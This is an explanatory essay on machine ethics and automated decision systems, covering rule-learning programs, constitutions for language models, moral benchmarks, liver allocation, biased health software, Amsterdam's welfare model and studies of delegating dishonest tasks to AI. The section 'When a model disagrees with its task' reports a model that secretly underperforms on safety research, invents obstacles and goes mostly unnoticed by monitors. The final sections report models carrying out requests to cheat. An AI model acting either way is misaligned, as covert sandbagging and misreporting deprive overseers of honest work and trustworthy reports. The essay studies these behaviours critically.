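GenEth starts with a principle general enough to permit every choice, then narrows it until it fits all the ethicists' verdicts and none of the opposite ones. From these two cases, it derives the rule that an action is preferable if it scores at least 1 point better on staying in lane, or if it scores no more than 1 point worse on either duty. People can read the resulting principle and trace it back to the cases behind it.

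The program also detects contradictions. If ethicists give opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, they have to add a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale. This check would be useful at the packaging plant. Managers who approved one call-out and rejected another with the same cost and rest period would have to explain the difference, and might realise that the scheduler needs a feature for the child at home.

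In what Anderson and Anderson call an Ethical Turing Test, ethicists agreed with the system's judgement on 123 of 140 questions (about 88 percent). That is a good result for a principle that people can inspect, but the ethicists had already described the situations in words. A car would have to determine on its own whether a driver was drifting from tiredness or avoiding broken glass.

GenEth can also infer a badly wrong principle if nobody thinks to include a particular case. In one of the Andersons' later cases, a driver is about to hit a person and has not begun to brake. The ethicists judge that the car should take control. But the principle that GenEth inferred from the first four cases would leave the driver in control, because it allows an action that is up to 3 points worse at preventing harm if the action does well enough on autonomy and staying in lane. Leaving the driver in control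 is only 2 points worse. Adding the case corrects the principle.

The principles are also limited because they set only minimum scores, so satisfying a duty better can never count against an action. GenEth can learn that autonomy matters less when a collision is likely, but unless the ethicists redefine the feature, it cannot learn that an operator's agreement to a shift counts against assigning it when that agreement followed a threat.

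### Penalising the morally worst decisions

In *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models*, Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2026) try to add moral considerations to models that learn from large sets of past decisions. They adapt expected shortfall, a financial measure of the average loss in the worst cases. They aim to avoid terrible decisions, even if the average decision gets no better.

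They give each decision an ethical judgement score, EJ, which is a weighted sum of ratings for its consequences, the intention behind it, and the principles it upholds or violates. A user who cares mainly about consequences might give them a weight of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. For n decisions, the expected moral shortfall is:

EMS = the minimum over τ of [τ + 1/(1 − θ) × (1/n) × the sum of max(τ − EJ, 0)]

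The threshold is τ, and only decisions that score below it add to the sum. If τ is 0 and four decisions score 0.6, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.5, the last two add 0.1 and 0.5. The number θ is supposed to control how many of the worst cases count. With θ at 0.05, the expression in brackets is about 0.16. Training minimises the model's usual prediction error plus λ times EMS, so a larger λ gives the moral penalty more influence.

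The printed formula is flawed because lowering τ always lowers the expression in brackets, however bad the decisions are, so the minimum is always at the lowest threshold the user allows. The finance formula measures losses, where higher is worse, so adapting it to a score where higher is better requires a minus sign before the first τ. The printed formula also divides by zero when θ is 1, a setting for which the paper reports results.

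Aijaz and colleagues tested their method on data on 770 graduate school applicants and 32,582 loan applicants. On admissions, a neural network was 98.3 percent accurate without the moral penalty, 97.4 percent with θ at 0.05, and 94.1 percent with θ at 0.08. On loans, the corresponding figures were 91.9, 91.0 and 89.0 percent. A simpler method, which overrode the network's decisions with a hard moral rule, reduced accuracy to 57.9 percent on admissions and 69.5 percent on loans.

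The penalty therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but accuracy is the wrong thing to measure here, because a penalty that did nothing would not reduce it at all. None of the published figures shows whether the decisions became fairer or spared anyone a serious harm.

The moral ratings are also open to dispute. In the loan data, someone who has defaulted on a loan gets 0.5 for principles upheld if their income is high, but 0 if it is low. A bank might consider that prudent, but many people would not call it fair. Aijaz and colleagues accept that other users could choose different ratings, and say that real applications would need ethicists to set them. But the method would still add up any ratings with fixed weights, so it would have trouble when one reason changes the importance of another.

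### Language models trained on written principles

People can describe a case to a language model in their own words instead of supplying a list of features or scores. Developers influence how the model handles these descriptions by writing principles in ordinary language and using them in training.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described an early method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a written principle, and rewrote them. The researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. The model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers used these choices to train a second model, and used its scores as the reward to train the first model further.

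The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is much longer and gives more space to reasons than to rules. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping anyone make biological weapons, but mostly relies on the model to weigh considerations together. Anthropic uses the text at several stages of training, and Claude helps produce training material from it, including sample conversations and rankings of possible answers.

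OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. It ranks instructions by source, so OpenAI's rules override a developer's instructions, which override a user's. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues explained how OpenAI trained models to reason about its written safety policies before answering. They showed a model the relevant policy, collected examples in which it reasoned well about the policy, and trained on those examples with the policy text removed, so the model had to learn to recall the policy on its own.

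With either method, the text affects the model only through training, which makes some answers more likely than others. A SLEEC rule in a robot's control software blocks a forbidden action every time the software detects the conditions that trigger the rule. Because a sentence in a constitution offers no such guarantee, it is good evidence of what the developer wants but weaker evidence of what the model will do.

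Companies that use these models often add written principles of their own. Software teams, for instance, keep instructions for coding agents in configuration files. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 33 philosophy papers on AI agents, recommends pairing such instructions with checks. It also notes that many ethical choices look like technical details. An agent that adds a feature to a program may also decide how long to keep users' personal data and whether a blind person can use the new screen. If a developer approves the whole change at once, perhaps nobody has made those choices deliberately.

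### What tests of moral judgement have found

Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). In their first study, models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to the same 22 dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When breaking a moral rule would have done more good than keeping it, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than the people did.

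A second study, with 474 participants, confirmed this preference and found another bias. Most of the models, unlike the participants, tended to answer "no", so changing the wording of a question could reverse their advice. A supervisor who asked whether to report a colleague's mistake and one who asked whether to keep quiet about it might both get a "no". A third study, with 491 participants, found both biases in the models' responses to everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The researchers then compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely cause of the biases.

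This result is worrying because the training developers use to make models behave well seems to have introduced the problem. But the problem is easy to check for. A plant that uses a model to advise on shift changes can ask each question both ways and send the case to a supervisor if the answers conflict.

In *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?*, the bioethicist Larry Churchill (2026) argues that ethics depends on emotion, imagination, memory and habit as well as reasoning, and that an AI could be excellent at moral reasoning but still fail to recognise an ethical issue.

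*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six leading models with non-experts and professional philosophers on moral test cases. The models generally did better than the non-experts on the usual kind of case, which makes the moral issue obvious. But when the researchers wrote new cases that hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse than the non-experts. Situations at work are more like these new cases. For example, a shift log might mention an operator's surgery once, between a note about a broken label printer and a delivery time.

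*MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) examines how models reach their answers, using 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria that experts wrote for judging the reasoning. The criteria cover whether a model identifies the relevant considerations, weighs them and gives advice that someone could follow. Models' results on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict how well they did, and larger models were not reliably better. A company therefore cannot assume that its best coding model will also give the best advice about staff.

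Good reasoning on a test may not show moral competence, because the model may be imitating moral reasoning from its training data. Haas and colleagues call this the "facsimile problem" in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026). They also point out that moral decisions involve many considerations at once and that standards differ between cultures. Evaluators can reduce the facsimile problem by using unfamiliar cases and changing one relevant detail at a time to see whether the answer changes when it should.

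Cheung, Kilov, Chiu and their colleagues all tested models from 2025 or earlier. Today's models are much more capable, so the particular biases they found may have shrunk or disappeared. More capable models have also produced a new kind of problem, which a questionnaire would probably not detect.

### When a model disagrees with its task

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a report on its GPT-6 Astra model. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. To investigate, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks with different descriptions. The model completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the tasks were described as research on making AI more capable, and about 10 percent when they were described as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

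The drop coincided with the model's ethical doubts. Some safety research looks bad out of context, such as teaching a model to evade its monitoring systems so that researchers can improve them. OpenAI thinks that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. Instead, the model did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The doubts and the poor work may therefore share a cause, rather than one causing the other.

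Suppose the packaging plant asks a model to write rosters with only the minimum legal rest, and the model judges this unfair to the night crew. It could write the rosters, write them and object, refuse, or produce poor rosters and report that nothing better is possible. If it refuses, the manager loses an afternoon but knows why. If it secretly does poor work, the manager may conclude that the plant has too few operators, and hire staff or cancel orders because of a false report. The crew gains little too, because nobody discusses whether the rosters are fair.

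A principal should therefore want a system that states its objection before it starts, and then either does the work properly or openly declines. Anthropic's constitution similarly allows Claude to act as a conscientious objector, but not to hand over deliberately weaker work while pretending it is the best Claude can do.

When a model judges a task to be wrong, open refusal would prevent most of the harm that secret resistance could prevent, and it lets people correct the model if it has misunderstood. Some people would object that secret resistance can be right, and that a clerk who quietly loses the files of people whom a cruel government wants to arrest may be a hero. But the clerk usually knows the situation well and takes a personal risk. A model often sees only a short description of its task, which may be misleading, and thousands of copies can make the same mistake at once.

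Refusal can also cause harm. A model that stops halfway through adjusting a ventilation system could endanger the people the refusal was meant to protect, so it needs a safe way to hand the task back. A principal who wants honest objections also has to avoid punishing them. If training gives every refusal a low score and a poor attempt a slightly higher one, a model may learn to make poor attempts instead of refusing. But a model that never objects would carry out dishonest instructions that many people would refuse.

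### Whether to build artificial moral agents

Some philosophers doubt that anyone should build machines to make moral decisions. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) examines the reasons researchers usually give for building them: such machines are inevitable, would prevent harm, are necessary for public trust, would prevent immoral use, would reason better than humans, and would help people understand morality.

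Van Wynsberghe and Robbins respond to the claim that moral machines are inevitable by arguing that working in a morally charged situation is different from having a moral role. For example, a system called Corti listens to emergency calls and estimates whether someone is having a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but a human operator decides what to do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also argue that if the concern is harm, people need safe machines, and calling them moral adds nothing.

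Eight researchers answered in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). Fabio Fossa argues that Corti is a poor counterexample because it is not autonomous. If a task requires moral judgement when a person does it, then automating the whole task hands that judgement to the system, whether or not the designers address it. The packaging plant's scheduler supports Fossa. When it took over the supervisor's telephone calls, it also took over the supervisor's moral role, although nobody had assigned it one.

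The Andersons reply that ethics involves more than avoiding harm. A robot looking after a small child might be right to push the child over, hurting them slightly, to keep them from running in front of a car. This is a fair point, though an engineer could describe the same robot as minimising total harm. Respecting a patient's wish to be left alone is a clearer example of something a safety rule would not cover.

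Adam Poulsen suggests a compromise in which the machine has limited freedom but safety always comes first. For example, an autonomous wheelchair could let an impatient user steer but take back control if the user was about to hit someone. Alejandro Rosas thinks a machine working in one narrow area can follow rules, because its designers have done the moral reasoning in advance. In his view, only a machine that deals with facts of every kind would need to reason morally for itself.

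In the same collection, Alan Winfield agreed with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that explicit ethical agents were not inevitable, and said that only a few laboratory prototypes existed. That description is now out of date, because companies sell language models that deal with facts of almost every kind and often give moral reasons for what they do. Whether these models really reason morally remains open. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues that artificial agents cannot act for the right reasons, even if they behave just as a virtuous person would. Ben Byford, another contributor to the replies, thinks this makes little difference if we care only about behaviour. The difference, like a machine's lack of a conscience, matters mainly when someone has to answer for the decision.

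The Andersons propose a practical limit on their own project. They hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree about what is right, and recommend keeping a human involved in such cases. GenEth can help identify these cases because it shows whether the ethicists disagree about which features matter, how strongly a feature is present or how much weight it deserves.

The rule is sensible but hard to apply as it stands. A system has to identify a case as controversial before it can refer it to anyone, and this is the task that the ethical controller's classifier and many language models do worst. Ethicists may also agree on a case when the people who will work the shifts do not. Sometimes there is no time to ask: if two fires start at once, waiting for a manager's judgement means falling back on the alarm, which led to nine deaths in the simulation instead of five.

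Organisations can avoid some of these problems by settling controversial questions before they come up. A plant could ask its workers whether the evacuation system may ever send some of them into greater danger to save others, and write the answer into the controller as a rule. For less urgent decisions, it could list the kinds that a person must always make, such as whether to assign a third consecutive week of nights, or any shift for someone who has just had surgery. The system would then only have to recognise the listed decisions, which is much easier than recognising every decision that someone might reasonably dispute.

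## Automated decisions in medicine and welfare

Public services often have to publish more about their automated decisions than factories do, so outsiders can check what a formula leaves out and compare its decisions with earlier ones made by people. Researchers and journalists have done this for a score that allocates donor livers in the United Kingdom, software that picks patients for extra care in the United States, and a model that screened welfare applications in Amsterdam.

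### Who gets a donor liver

Until March 2018, British transplant centres had first claim on livers from their own area. As Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, each centre chose among its patients according to how much they seemed to need a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, replaced this system with a national ranking for livers from donors who die of a brain injury, which make up about half of the supply. Doctors at the nearest centre still choose the patient when a donor's heart has stopped.

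According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the service considered three goals for the ranking. The first was to prevent deaths on the waiting list by putting the sickest people first. The second was to get the most from each liver by favouring the people likely to live longest after a transplant. The service chose the third, which was to favour the people who would gain the most extra life from a transplant. This takes account of both how sick people are and how long they are likely to live afterwards.

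The *National Liver Offering Scheme* defines the Transplant Benefit Score as a patient's estimated five-year survival with the particular liver on offer, minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the formula uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. NHS Blood and Transplant, which published the scheme, offers the liver to the patient with the highest score. That patient's doctors can turn it down, but they cannot normally give it to another patient of their choice.

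The five-year limit matters most for people who could live a long time. Suppose two patients are compatible with the same liver.

| | 30-year-old | 62-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 2 | 1 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 30 | 12 |
| Gain over a whole lifetime | 28 | 11 |
| Gain over the first five years | 3 | 4 |

The younger patient would gain 17 more years than the older one but ranks second, because the score counts at most five years for any patient. If both patients would survive five years with the liver, the ranking depends only on who would die sooner without it. The younger patient would come first only if the limit were longer than 13 years.

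Modelling based on 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, supplemented with synthetic data, showed a similar pattern. Patients aged 60 or over were no more ill than those aged 25 to 49 on the standard British measure of severity. The formula predicted similar survival for both groups after a transplant, 1,599 and 1,573 days out of a possible 1,826. Without a transplant, it predicted 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger ones. The median score was therefore 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely before they were ill enough to qualify for a transplant, while many younger patients had to become urgently ill before an offer was likely. The American and Eurotransplant schemes do not give priority by age.

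The difference may partly reflect a real danger to older patients, but the predictions behind it are uncertain. Few people are still on the waiting list after two years, so the service's statisticians had little data on years three to five. They later used an estimated survival curve instead. They also adjusted the original model because the sickest patients tend to leave the list when they get a transplant, which can make waiting look safer than it is.

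A longer limit would not necessarily put the youngest first either. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares survival with and without a transplant over more than 12 years. Patients aged 18 to 29 gained 4.9 years, those aged 30 to 49 gained 6.4, those aged 50 to 69 gained 6.3, and those aged 70 or over gained 3.7. The youngest gained less than middle-aged patients because they also survived longer without a transplant. If British patients are similar, counting more years would remove much of the older group's advantage without reversing it.

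Doctors were among the first to notice a problem with the algorithm used to allocate livers for transplant in the UK. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) raised it in The Lancet, in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. The BBC reported in *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argued in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seemed unable to get a liver however ill they became.

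The transplant service replied that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system saves lives. Before the system started, the service had some evidence that it would. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation in which ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life across the population.

The results since 2018 give the claim moderate support. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* tracks the share of adults who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. It was 10 to 11 percent before the scheme, 6 percent in the scheme's first year, 12 percent for people who joined in the first year of the pandemic, and 8 percent for those who joined in 2023–24. Of that last group, 61 percent got a transplant within a year, compared with 71 percent in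 2016–17. If livers were going to people who would otherwise die soon, one would expect fewer deaths even with fewer transplants.

Part of the gain may only be a delay, because more people are still waiting at the end of the year. Two years after joining, 12 percent of the 2022–23 group had died or become too ill, compared with 12 to 14 percent before the scheme. A comparison over time also cannot separate the effect of the score from other changes in medicine.

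The service has changed the formula several times. In October 2022 it updated the estimates using data from more recent patients, and in May 2023 it stopped considering whether a patient was in hospital. When the service updated its kidney and pancreas schemes in September 2019, it accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme that affected which patients appeared in the ranking, and took eight days to remove it.

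In a joint statement published as PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), patient charities asked for independent experts to review the calculation and for the service to share it openly. A committee has since finished a formal review of the scheme. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin*, Ian Rowe, one of the doctors who criticised the score in The Lancet, will lead the changes with Lisa Mumford. The score remains part of the current scheme, according to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2026).

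### Cost in place of need

Many American health systems run programmes for patients with complicated illnesses and use commercial software to find patients for them. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explains that the programmes give sicker patients more organised attention to try to prevent serious complications and reduce costs. Without the software, staff would have to identify these patients from their own knowledge and records.

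One widely used algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost and treated a high prediction as a sign of need. Using cost this way was common. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher, said that cost summarises a person's health needs efficiently and that many datasets already contain it.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. The American health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients who need the same care, partly because Black patients have less access to care. The algorithm used predicted spending to estimate need, so it rated Black patients as healthier than they were.

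Suppose two people both have diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. One sees specialists every month, and their care costs $12,000 a year. The other cannot get time off work for appointments, and their care costs $7,000. An algorithm that ranks patients by predicted cost would place the second person lower, even if it predicted both figures exactly. Yet that person may have more to gain from help with organising their care. A buyer who tested only how accurately the software predicted cost would find nothing wrong.

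Correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. In a programme with 1,000 places, that means 465 Black patients instead of 177, so at least 288 places would go to different people.

The remedy was to change what the algorithm predicted. According to the summary of *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* in the journal *Science*, no longer using cost in place of need eliminated the racial bias in predicting who needed extra care. Other measures of illness can have a milder form of the same fault, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues described the algorithm as typical of an approach used across the industry, so a health system that buys such software should ask exactly what it predicts and who is likely to be missing from the data.

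### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew the danger of biased algorithms before it built an algorithm of its own. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's initial screening. The city hoped to investigate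 fewer people, find a larger share of faulty applications and save 2.4 million euros a year.

The city let journalists examine the result. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* draws on several versions of the model and on tests the city ran for the journalists on data it could not legally share. Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. They excluded gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them, such as postcodes.

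The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn earlier caseworkers' mistakes along with their good judgement. The sample was also unusual because more than half of its cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, asked the city to stop, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed some variables that the council considered discriminatory, including age, and carried on.

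The city then had to decide what a fair result would be. It chose to compare the percentage of applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and several other measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
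| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the last, because its flags on them were more often mistaken. When the rate of faulty applications differs between groups, no realistic model can eliminate all these gaps, for the same arithmetical reason as in the example of the warehouse that predicts back trouble.

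The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they automate. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications worth investigating, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. They did the reverse for the other applications. The gap on the city's measure almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model appeared to be 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

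The correction widened other gaps, including the difference in a flag's reliability between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and the correction made this worse. The city did not notice because its bias analysis had not covered parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that balancing one characteristic would not protect people who combined several, such as migrant women.

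In the spring and summer of 2023, the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and Lighthouse Reports found it hardly any better at identifying applications that deserved investigation. It was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The extra flags suggest that the threshold was too low, which would have been easy to fix, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

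The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports points out that the model replaced the caseworkers' initial review during the trial, so the city could not compare the two directly. Both assessments of the model's performance are therefore less certain.

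The trial was also small for measuring bias. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, or about 22 percent more women than men. Even if it treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time. With that result, the city could neither show that the model discriminated nor rule it out.

Paul de Koning, who managed the trial, wanted about another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, stopped the project. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists Smart Check as out of use, and caseworkers again decide whom to investigate.

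### Wrong measurements and disputed values

A system can fail because it measures the wrong thing or because people disagree with its goal. One way to tell which has happened is to ask whether people would still object if the system had perfect information about whatever its designers wanted to know.

The designers of the American software wanted to find people who needed care, but cost was a poor measure of that. An exact measure of how ill everyone was would have largely resolved the complaint about the software. However, the programmes were also supposed to save money. Patients who cost little offer little to save, so a health system that cared mainly about savings might keep predicting cost even after learning about the bias, and its critics would then have to argue about its goal.

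Even if the liver scheme's predictions were perfect, someone would have to decide whether survival beyond five years should count. Perfect predictions would correct any implausible scores, but the 30-year-old in the example would still rank below the 62-year-old, whose five-year gain really is larger. Someone also has to decide whether time spent waiting should count. The scheme ignores it for most patients because research found that it did not help achieve any of the three goals the service had considered. But none of those goals was to honour the claim of a person who has already waited two years, so the research could not show whether that claim deserves any weight.

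The service can change such a priority without improving its predictions, as it has done for hearts. According to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026), children used to rank behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. After pressure from doctors and families over children's much longer waits, the service announced on December 2, 2026, that it would give children significantly higher priority from the following week.

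Smart Check had both problems. If it had identified every faulty application without error, the city would have had no false positives to distribute between groups. But the Participation Council would still have objected to scoring everyone who asks for help, and De Zwart would still have asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

Amsterdam considered ethics more thoroughly than most organisations do, but it focused mostly on how to do a chosen task fairly. City councillor Elisabeth IJmker learned of the project only in the month its trial was due to start, after years of development. She thought the council still needed to debate when, if ever, profiling people is justified. Settling that question earlier might have saved the city the cost of the model or given the developers a clearer standard to meet.

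### Whether people had decided better

The old way of allocating livers was probably worse for older patients, though it may well have been better for younger ones. The national scheme shifted livers from younger to older patients, and death rates on the waiting list, which had differed by age, became roughly equal. Under the old system, patients' chances also depended on which centre was offered a liver and how its doctors judged need. The national scheme keeps some of the doctors' discretion, because they still allocate about half of all livers themselves and can help a patient whom the score ranks too low.

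It is less clear whether American patients would do better without the software. Staff can recognise needs that never appear in a bill, but they can refer only the people they know about, and they most easily overlook patients with poor access to care. Replacing the original algorithm with the corrected one is better than going back to referrals alone, provided staff can still add people it misses.

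In Amsterdam, neither the caseworkers nor the model, Smart Check, had a good record. When the city stopped the model, it returned to a caseworker process that its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, was troubled that stopping it also meant deciding to keep the old bias. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the caseworkers discriminated and said her group had always maintained this.

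Abandoning Smart Check was still reasonable. The city had no convincing evidence that the model was better, and a faulty model would have applied its bias to every applicant. But the tests had also measured caseworkers' mistakes, which is rare, and the city could have responded by retraining them or having a second person check some of their decisions. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, then postponed it several times.

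## How delegation changes the conduct of those who delegate

Amsterdam's tests compared how caseworkers and a model made the same decision. Delegation can also change what people ask for. A manager who would never falsify a rest period in a shift log might still give software a target that it can meet only by falsifying one.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this possibility in 13 experiments, grouped into four studies. They examined the people who give instructions (the principals) separately from the people and machines that carry them out (the agents).

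### Vague instructions and cheating

In the first two studies, participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

The first study randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. In the second study, of 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. Honesty rates were very similar in the two studies. In the third study, people wrote instructions in their own words.

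| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | about 95% |
| Explicit rules | Chose the number to report for each of the six possible rolls | about 75% |
| Training data | Picked an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | about 50% |
| High-level goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |
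| Natural language | Wrote an instruction | about 75% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who sets the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has spelled out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the lie for the machine to work out and can believe that they only asked for a good result.

This explanation fits the order of the three machine interfaces but not all of the results. Explicit rules offer no such cover, yet honesty still fell from 95 to 75 percent, which the researchers had not expected. Merely having something else make the report seems to make cheating easier. The researchers also predicted that more people would delegate when the interface was vague, but this did not happen, so people who used the cover when they had it did not seem to seek it out.

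The dial itself may have added to the effect, since five of its seven settings lay between honesty and maximum profit and could have tempted some people to cheat a little. Careless clicking, however, cannot explain most of the cheating. If people had picked settings at random, 14 percent would have counted as honest, which is close to the observed rate, but only 14 percent would have chosen maximum profit. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the participants who used the dial cheated to the fullest extent.

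This affects the argument that written weights make a factory's choices easier to dispute. A slider between "labour cost" and "crew wellbeing" also sets a weight, but a manager can move it without learning who will lose sleep. If the software showed that the new setting gives one operator a fourth night shift in a row, and asked the manager to confirm it, the manager would find it much harder to claim ignorance. Köbis and colleagues similarly recommend avoiding interfaces that let people who delegate claim not to know how a machine will interpret their instructions.

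They also suggest always letting people do the task themselves. In the third and fourth studies, 74 percent of participants said they would prefer to do so in future, including most of those who had cheated.

### Who carries out a dishonest instruction

In the third study, 390 principals each wrote one instruction for a human agent and one for a language model. The principals said that about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, while independent raters said that 40 percent did. The principals did not ask the language model for significantly more cheating than they asked of the human agent.

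The fourth study replaced the die with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35 percent of it to the Red Cross. Here, principals wanted human agents to declare slightly more of the income on average (85.0 percent) than machines (82.9 percent). Neither human raters nor a language model could detect this difference in the wording of the instructions. The experiments therefore show clearly that people request more cheating from a machine than they commit themselves, but give only weak evidence that they request more from a machine than from a human assistant.

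The agents' compliance differed much more than the requests did. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and offered them up to 50 cents for reporting what the principal wanted. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that people complied with 42 percent of the requests for full cheating, while GPT-4 complied with 93 percent. In the tax game, the rates were 26 percent for people and 61 percent for GPT-4.

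Of the 390 instructions written for machines, 55 asked for full cheating. At these compliance rates, human agents would have carried out about 23 of them and GPT-4 about 51. An organisation that replaced clerks with a model could see about twice as much fraud even if its managers were no less honest. Cheap, quick delegation could also lead people to give more instructions, which would raise the total further, although machines may leave more evidence.

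In the tax game, when principals asked for no income to be declared, human agents were no more likely than the machine to be fully honest, but they were far more likely to compromise by declaring part of the income. Köbis and colleagues found that human agents and the machine each declared all of it 35 percent of the time. Human agents declared part of it in 39 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the machine.

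### What the guardrails did

The researchers then tried to make four models refuse. Without any safeguard, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and Llama 3.3 with 79 percent. The researchers wrote three warnings:

- A general reminder said that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity.
- A specific reminder said that misreporting the die roll is dishonest.
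- A prohibition said that the model was not permitted to misreport die rolls under any circumstances.

The researchers placed each warning either in the system prompt, which an operator writes and users do not see, or at the end of the principal's message. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, mostly refused to cheat under all six arrangements. The other three mostly complied unless the prohibition came at the end of the principal's message.

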